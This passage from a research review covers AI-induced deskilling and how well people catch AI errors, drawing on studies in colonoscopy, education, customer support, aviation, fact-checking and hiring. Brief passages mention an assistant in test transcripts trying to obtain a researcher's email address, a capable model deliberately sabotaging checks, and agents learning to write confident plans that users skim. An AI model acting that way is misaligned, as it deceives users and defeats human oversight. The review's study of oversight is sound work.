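The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the software wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Doctors may have hurried to get through the extra procedures, although their total workload probably rose by less, because screening had stopped.

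The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination. Sánchez, whose review found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling, names seasonal variation as another possible cause.

The results with AI give some evidence that the patients had changed. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about eight points, according to a pooled analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If the doctors had got worse only when working without AI, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the old unaided rate, but it was three points lower. That difference could be due to chance, to there being fewer adenomas to find, or to the doctors looking less carefully even with the AI on.

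The drop was also uneven. Detection fell by about 12 and 8 points at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand and, judging from the study's figures, by about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if AI has no effect, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the pattern.

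Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. They had decades of experience, had used the software for only about three months, and still did 47% of their procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, which would make them more like Clara than Anna.

In one of several letters responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have redirected their attention rather than lost ability. A doctor who trusts software to spot growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the Polish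 data can't test it because they don't show how long doctors spent looking or whether other parts of their work improved. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

### No drop in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

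| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their gain, but this retained gain disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than at the start and three less often.

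Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this study with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may look less carefully without it, then recover once it is gone for good. That would be a lapse of effort, since a lost skill should still have been missing in the last phase of the Norwegian study.

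But the Norwegian study is a weak test of whether relying on AI erodes skill, because its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it and so may hardly have relied on it. The estimate for this group is also too imprecise to rule out a drop of about five points, close to the six-point drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

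The explanation based on continued use also fits poorly with results from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. Their detection rate without AI did not fall. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving, even in the rooms without it.

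The doctors could have improved over three years through experience alone, and there was no comparison group that worked entirely without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also points out that the research team included developers of the software. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, participants and method to support firm conclusions.

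### High practice scores and a worse exam

The evidence about learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign beginners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment included about fifty classrooms in three grades and ran for four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

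In each session, students practised mathematics problems on material their teachers had already covered, then took an exam without any help. Everyone had the textbook and their notes while practising. One group also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and another also had a GPT-4 tutor whose instructions, written with teachers' input, were meant to protect learning.

| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
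|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If students without AI averaged 50 points on the exam, those who had practised with the plain chatbot would average about 41.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both kinds of AI greatly helped students learn, although one did harm and the other made no detectable difference. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, but didn't think they had learned less. Students with the tutor more often asked for help or tried the problem themselves.

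Like Ben, these students hadn't yet mastered the material, and copying answers replaced the practice that would have taught them. The 52-engineer trial of a coding assistant found something similar among adults learning a new programming tool.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in all, that measured effort as well as accuracy. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some could use GPT-5 on the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it every solution in advance, so people could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

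People who had used the AI solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But a flaw in the design exaggerated the gap. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people could pass by using the AI. The researchers kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others.

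The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. The researchers report that a third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave similar results.

Ten minutes is too short to forget fractions, so something else must explain the gap. People who had just been given instant solutions may have been less willing to do the work, and they could skip problems without losing pay. But even if the AI group had solved all the extra problems they skipped, at least about half of the gap would have remained in each experiment. The rest may come from half-hearted attempts or from missed practice, since the other group had already worked through about a dozen similar problems.

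At the end of the second experiment, people said how they had used the AI.

| How people used the AI | People | Solved without it | Skipped without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. This does not show that asking for hints is safe, because people chose how to use the AI. In the table, those who ignored the AI did 12 points better than those who never had it, although neither group got any help. Those who ignored it must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested in the task from the start.

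### Support staff who stayed fast during outages

People can also keep what they learn from an AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service.

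The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. Compared with before its introduction, chats were about 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working and 15% to 25% shorter during breakdowns. Agents who lost the assistant a month after getting it were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* concludes that the assistant helped agents learn answers and remember them.

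The exact figures are uncertain. An assistant is unlikely to help more when it is off than when it is on, so the larger time saving during breakdowns suggests that the estimates are imprecise or that customers had simpler questions then. Breakdowns were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month were faster during later breakdowns, while those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were not. This makes the learning account more convincing, because ordinary experience on the job should have improved both groups. Still, agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who followed it may have been keener to learn.

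### Why copying taught some people and not others

A common explanation is that AI harms learning when it gives answers and helps when it shows how to reach them. The experiment in Turkey supports the claim that giving answers harms learning, because it randomly assigned students to the plain chatbot or the tutor. But the support agents also received ready-made answers, and those who used them most seem to have learned the most.

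The difference may be whether the answer can be reused. An agent who sees a good reply to a question about payroll can give it to the next customer who asks. Someone who copies "1/2" as the answer to a fraction problem has learned nothing that will help with the next one, because the skill is working through the steps. The agents also had to decide whether each suggestion suited the customer, and then saw how the customer reacted. They adopted only 38% of suggestions on average, so they still did much of the work themselves.

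Seeing the steps can teach people a method. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Mathematics hints written by ChatGPT raised scores by 17%, compared with about 2% for people who practised without hints. Gains from hints written by human tutors were not significantly different from those with ChatGPT's hints. The guided tutor in Turkey showed no such benefit, perhaps because the comparison students had a textbook and notes.

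This suggests that an AI's effect on a skill depends on which part of the work it takes over. For instance, a marker on a colonoscopy screen shows the doctor where a growth is, but also what one looks like. It could make her less practised at searching for growths and better at recognising them. A single detection rate would combine the two effects, which may be one reason the colonoscopy studies disagree.

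### Years of automation in offices and cockpits

A few minutes or months of AI use reveal little about what happens over a career, but older forms of automation provide longer-term evidence. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that stopped using a system that had automated part of its accounting. Its accountants had lost routine knowledge of the work, but the loss stayed hidden until the company discontinued the system. The change disrupted daily work until employees found ways to cope.

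This is closer to Anna's case than anything in the colonoscopy studies. But it is a case study of one company, and nobody had tested the accountants before automation, so it can't show how much skill they lost. It is more useful for showing that an organisation may be unable to see deskilling in its ordinary results, because while the software works, the output looks fine whether or not anyone could still produce it by hand.

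Better measurements come from studies of pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time. Only two said they ever practised by switching off both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer, and none practised navigating by radio beacons, which the flight computer had replaced.

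The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map, knowing which step came next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of almost 4,700 feet, which looks more like forgetting a step than poor control of the aircraft.

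These results fit a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' physical skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly. Mengelkoch and colleagues could measure this loss directly because they tested the same pilots before and after the break. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so some of the weaknesses they found may have been there all along.

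Airline pilots are supposed to stay in practice by checking the automation's work as they fly. In a study of 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on did worse on tasks that tested their thinking. A study this small doesn't prove that inattention caused the worse performance, but it suggests that supervising a machine maintains a skill only if the person follows what the machine is doing.

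### Less ground for disagreeing

Losing a skill leads to convergence only indirectly, through the wrong answers that people fail to reject. To reject one, a person has to check it and also be able to tell that it is wrong, so

catch rate = share of the AI's errors she checks × share of those she recognises as errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 80% of the AI's wrong answers and recognises 75% of those as wrong, so she catches 60% of the errors. If years of assistance lower both figures to 60%, she catches only 36%. Moderate declines in effort and skill can together cause a large drop in the errors caught, because the two rates multiply.

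A weaker judge also has good reason to defer more to the model. For the museum planner, the best weight for the model was 0.8. If she loses practice and her typical error grows from 100 visitors to 150, while the model's stays at 50, that weight rises to 150² ÷ (150² + 50²), or 0.9. If she uses the new weight, she will share more of the model's error whenever it is wrong, even if she is neither biased nor lazy.

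This requires her to know that she has become worse. The students in Turkey didn't notice that they had learned less, and the accountants' loss of skill stayed hidden as long as the system ran. People who overestimate their own skill may keep disagreeing with the AI as often as before but be wrong more often when they do, so their judgment would get worse without moving toward the model's errors.

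Researchers have tested whether people lose skills much more than whether that loss makes them worse at catching AI errors. Bastani and colleagues warn that people who never learn a skill may be unable to check an AI's work, but their exam contained no AI answers to check. The AI in the fraction experiments was always right, so participants had no errors to catch. The colonoscopy studies counted growths that doctors found without AI, not growths they found after the AI missed them. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that doctors who search for the software's marks instead of for growths may overlook whatever it fails to mark.

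The simulated 747 flights come closest to testing whether people lose this skill. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of failed instruments, so the pilots had to notice the failures themselves. Many of the pilots' difficulties were in noticing these failures and in navigating. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without such warnings, and those pilots might have missed the same failures.

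An easy extension of the fraction experiment would be to have both groups, after practising with or without AI, check a chatbot's worked solutions, some of which contained mistakes. If the people who had practised with AI accepted more of the wrong solutions, their lack of practice would have made them converge on the chatbot's errors. If both groups caught the same share, it would suggest that spotting a mistake takes less skill than solving the problem, and that people can lose some skill without becoming worse at overseeing AI.

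## Can people who rely on AI help still catch its mistakes?

People who rely on AI help catch some of its mistakes, but often fewer than they would have caught alone. Much depends on what the AI shows them. In the best experiment on this question, people who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict often accepted its wrong answers, while people who saw only the evidence it had gathered did not. But on hard questions, people miss most of an AI's mistakes even when the AI hasn't influenced them.

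Average accuracy is a poor measure of someone whose job is to check an AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 90% of the time. That reviewer is slightly more accurate than the person in the earlier thousand-case example, who caught 40% of the AI's errors. The share of errors caught isn't enough on its own either, because a reviewer who rejects every answer to a yes-or-no question catches every error. The employer also needs to know how often the reviewer overturns correct answers.

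### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Providers must also design the system so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

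These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the part of the Act that contains them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. In a flight simulator study, explaining the bias to students beforehand reduced the number of false directives they followed, but it didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many of an AI's errors reviewers must catch, so a company could probably comply even if its well-informed reviewers missed most of them.

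### Sending the hard cases to people

The most detailed evidence on what helps a reviewer comes from the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. An earlier section described the part covering 280 difficult sentences. The full set had 1,918, all from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users. Three trained raters voted on whether each sentence was accurate, and the study treated the majority vote as correct.

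The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs with that verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if 36 of 40 usable runs produced a verdict of "accurate", the AI's confidence was 90%.

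The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while paid raters working alone averaged 75.1%. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore tried *routing*, accepting the AI's answer when it was confident and sending the other sentences to people, which raised accuracy across all the sentences to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

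The percentages work out to about 236 sentences on which the AI was wrong. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences routed to people, which is an efficient use of their time, since they read only 15% of the material. But the other 125 or so were in sentences on which the AI was confident and which nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have caught fewer than half of the AI's errors.

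### Nine kinds of help

The researchers next compared nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 raters. In the table, "better" and "worse" mean a difference from unaided raters that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
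| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear effect |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear effect |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect |

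The version with quotations, reasoning and a verdict had the largest effects in both directions. Judging from their overall score, raters who saw it caught only about 45% of the AI's errors, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. They did worse even though every display carried a warning that it could be misleading.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Even when the AI's verdict is wrong, the quotations behind it can be good, and someone who sees them without the verdict can still draw the right conclusion.

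Jain and colleagues call the quotations the only form of help that worked when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Their results are less clear-cut, because three other forms also helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. Raters using those three caught somewhat fewer errors than unaided raters, and one of the drops was close to statistically significant, but the quotations did not clearly outperform any of the three overall. The evidence is stronger that a verdict does harm when it comes with something persuasive, such as an argument or a confidence score.

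The researchers promised some raters double pay if at least 80% of their answers were right, but this did not solve the problem. With this incentive, unaided raters were right on about 67% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61% without it. Raters who had the incentive but saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse, so lack of effort can't be the whole explanation. Raters may have ignored the two opposing cases because these contained about twice as much text as any other display.

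### What changed with practice

Combining routing with quotations gave the best result. In a follow-up experiment, a majority vote among raters given quotations was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which brought accuracy across the full set to 91.3%. About 43 errors remained in the sentences that people had judged, and about 125 more in the sentences that nobody had examined.

Some of this gain probably came from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the follow-up. In a later wave, raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help, well above the original 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the fullest form of help, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With routing but no help, these raters reached 90.3% on the full set.

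So a display that helps beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve. A company that tests its display only when its reviewers are new to the work could keep using it long after it starts to mislead them.

### When people would have been wrong anyway

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing on a harder mixture of questions, including graduate-level science, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote among unaided people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have added no more than 8.9 points. The actual routing added 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

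The researchers then showed people the AI's two leading answers to the questions on which it was least confident. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a sign of over-reliance, but these people did no worse than people without help, with a catch rate of 24.6% compared with 19.3%. Most people would have got these questions wrong anyway, so adopting the AI's answer usually replaced one mistake with another.

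The researchers let everyone search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which weakens the comparison. Still, people who didn't see the AI's answers caught only about one error in five, so they would have been poor overseers on these questions anyway. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have done much better on the science.

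Routing by confidence failed on the transcripts about deception because the AI's confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. But people and the AI tended to notice different things. In one group of transcripts, people spotted an assistant trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI spotted suspicious links. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence, but the pattern comes from a small number of transcripts and nobody has tested the idea.

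The researchers also had the AI split each question into parts and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. On the 17 deception transcripts in this test, the method produced no right answers. The AI based the parts on the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to catch the deception.

### A bias that no single decision reveals

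In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Each round showed the résumés of five men. Four were equally well qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone chose him. Participants had to pick three people to interview, so in every remaining round they chose two men from one group and one from the other. They showed no clear preference for either group when they had no AI, or when the AI recommended one man from each.

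When a simulated AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. Which group the AI recommended made little difference. When the AI's bias was milder, at levels based on tests of real models, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices substantially toward them. For high-status jobs, an AI that recommended only the other group made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

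Participants had to choose between equally good candidates, and following the AI was an easy way to do it. They might not have followed it if that meant rejecting a clearly better applicant, so the 90% figure probably overstates how much a biased AI could influence an experienced recruiter. But the candidates' equal quality also made the bias hard to catch, because each shortlist was defensible and the problem appeared only across many shortlists.

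In a survey cited by the University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The university also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, but none of the pairwise comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

### Why a better AI can be harder to check

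Checking becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. Suppose a check takes a reviewer two minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets past her takes up an hour of her time later. Checking is worth her time as long as the AI is wrong more than about once in 18 answers. If the AI is wrong on 10% of answers, she checks them all, and 4% go out wrong. If her employer buys a better AI that is wrong on 5%, checking is no longer worth her time, so she stops, and 5% go out wrong. The final work is now worse even though the AI is better. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of answers, the final work would have fewer errors than it did originally, even without checking.

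Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that professional recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on applications than recruiters with a weaker one. They also judged the applicants less accurately.

People can also miss rare errors while they are trying to find them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers looking for an object in cluttered images missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Radiologists in a screening programme also look for something rare, although they have far more training than the volunteers did. The errors that a good AI system still makes may also be harder for anyone to see, as with the flaws in code written by capable models.

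People may stop checking an AI's answers for reasons other than the rarity of its errors. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. People also became more confident when they used it, even after it had misled them.

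### Checking an agent's work

In most of these experiments, people judged one answer at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before answering, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology company as they worked with a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The employees and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The agent listed all its steps, but people found the list long and repetitive.

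The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These groups were very small, but the results fit the DeepMind finding that showing an AI's reasoning can make its mistakes more convincing.

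Mitchell and colleagues argue that the agents companies now build lead people to stop checking altogether. An agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it prompts users for approval so often that they stop looking at what they approve. The more work it takes over, the less its user knows about the task when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. If developers count a tired user's approval as a success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment that shows it.

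One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must follow as they happen. It also cites users who report losing concentration. Such reports can't settle whether people will adapt. The DeepMind raters did get better with practice, though they judged single sentences at their own pace.

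Another objection is that better explanations and records will make agents easy enough to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that a tired person won't read them closely and that an explanation can itself anchor the person's judgment. The aquarium researchers' new display slightly supports their view. A third objection is that better-behaved AI will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers currently train models partly on users' preferences, and that users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, which may be the ones they scrutinise least.

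### Can a weak check be worse than none?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a rule requiring human review may do harm if people can't do the checking it requires. A promise of review can legitimise a flawed system that officials might otherwise have rejected, and it can shift blame for the system's failures onto the employee who reviews its output.

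Suppose a fraud-detection tool would wrongly flag 10% of benefit claimants. A city council would normally refuse to buy it, but approves it because caseworkers will review every flag. If they catch 40% of the errors, the city still wrongly accuses 6% of claimants because of a tool it would not have bought without the promise of review.

The answer to Green depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the council would have bought the tool anyway, the caseworkers reduce wrongful accusations from 10% to 6%, which is worthwhile. Even heavily influenced reviewers can be better than none. The DeepMind raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on about 70% of the difficult sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI alone.

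A second answer is that oversight can extend beyond a single person judging a single output. Gaube and colleagues describe one layer of oversight in which someone monitors a system's results over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned, and another in which compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst who compared a thousand shortlists could find the hiring bias that no individual recruiter noticed. But Gaube and colleagues share part of Green's concern, warning that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

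Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify a system before they adopt it, including with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The measured share of errors that human overseers catch would be obvious evidence to request, but Article 14 does not require it.

### Does the second check have to be human?

Oversight needs a check that doesn't fail whenever the AI fails. A person can provide one, and a second model, a software test or a search of an official register might too. The earlier test of a code reviewer's independence could apply to any of these.

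The main argument against using a second model is that models make many of the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

A second model can be a better check on an AI than a person, even if it shares more of the AI's errors, because accuracy matters too. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, and either a second model or a person answers the same cases separately. The second model is also wrong on 10%, and the person is wrong on 20%. Suppose also that their errors correlate with the AI's at the levels Shi and colleagues found, 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between unaided people and models. By the earlier formula for joint errors,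 the AI and the second model would both be wrong on 6.4% of cases, and the AI and the person on 6.9%. The second model would also raise fewer false alarms, disagreeing with the AI when the AI was right on 3.6% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the person.

The second model is slightly better on these numbers. But the trend in Goel and colleagues' results suggests that the correlation between models might rise to 0.8. If it did, the two models would both be wrong on 8.2% of cases, and the person would miss fewer errors than the second model. The choice therefore depends on measurements an employer would have to make for its own work.

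Some of the best reasons for keeping people involved are also not reflected in average correlations. Jain and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately sabotage the checking process, and that people have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. They add that finding out what people want requires asking them. Neither point requires a person to review every output, so software could still do most of the routine checking.

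### Months and years of working together

Researchers know very little about how catch rates change over months or years. The hiring experiment took about 25 minutes, and most DeepMind raters worked for no more than a few hours in each round. The colonoscopy study in Japan lasted three years but did not measure catch rates.

Long experience with an AI could make a reviewer better or worse at catching its mistakes. She might learn where it tends to fail and look there first. But she might also see a thousand right answers in a row and reasonably conclude that the next one needs no checking. Her employer may also replace the model several times a year, and each version may fail in different places, so what she learned about the old model's weaknesses could lead her to check the wrong things.

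## Which working practices keep human judgment independent?

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's has the best experimental support, but it protects the first judgment better than the final one. People sometimes abandon a correct answer when the AI disagrees, or keep a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected. Warnings help a little, and written explanations can make things worse. Inserted test cases and regular unaided work are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested them properly in AI-assisted work.

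### Answering before the AI does

Someone who answers a case before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this practice and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. On a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

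Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing functions* because they are meant to make people stop and think. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
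|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost on cases where the AI was wrong. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, people with these designs probably did slightly worse where the AI was right. The averages imply about 67% accuracy on those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any pause rather than from answering first.

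People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could easily choose a bad one. Forcing people to think may also increase automation bias in some settings, as *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such designs did so.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) separated people's first judgments from their final ones. In the experiment, 150 people judged the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, with a simulated AI that was wrong about the last defendant. Of those who judged this defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

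The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group when they had the same choice, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine defendants, had similar results. The people who judged first again made better initial judgments, but once both groups had seen the AI's assessments, 31% of that group and 30% of the other were right about all three defendants the AI got wrong.

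In the first experiment, most of the people who ended up wrong had not adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 finished with the right answer, 10 with the AI's, and 32 with a "medium" probability of guilt. The AI's error seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. Fewer people catch the error as a result, but becoming unsure is only partial convergence toward it.

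Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person judge first, an AI give a second opinion, and someone else settle any disagreement. This keeps a correct first answer available even if the person who gave it would have abandoned it. It works only if the third judge can tell which answer is right, as in the earlier thousand-case example.

The same principle applies to reading, so anyone who needs an independent view of a document should read it before its summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary. The researchers had rewritten some of the summaries to reverse their tone. The summaries influenced opinions more when people read them before the reviews, whereas the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated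 how much the summaries had influenced them.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects people from its influence on the current case. But Glickman and Sharot's experiments showed that what people have learned from the AI's answers to earlier cases still carries over.

### Clinging to the first answer

A person's own first answer can also become an anchor. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and they reported 71% of the findings it flagged. The other eight, who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, reported 65%.

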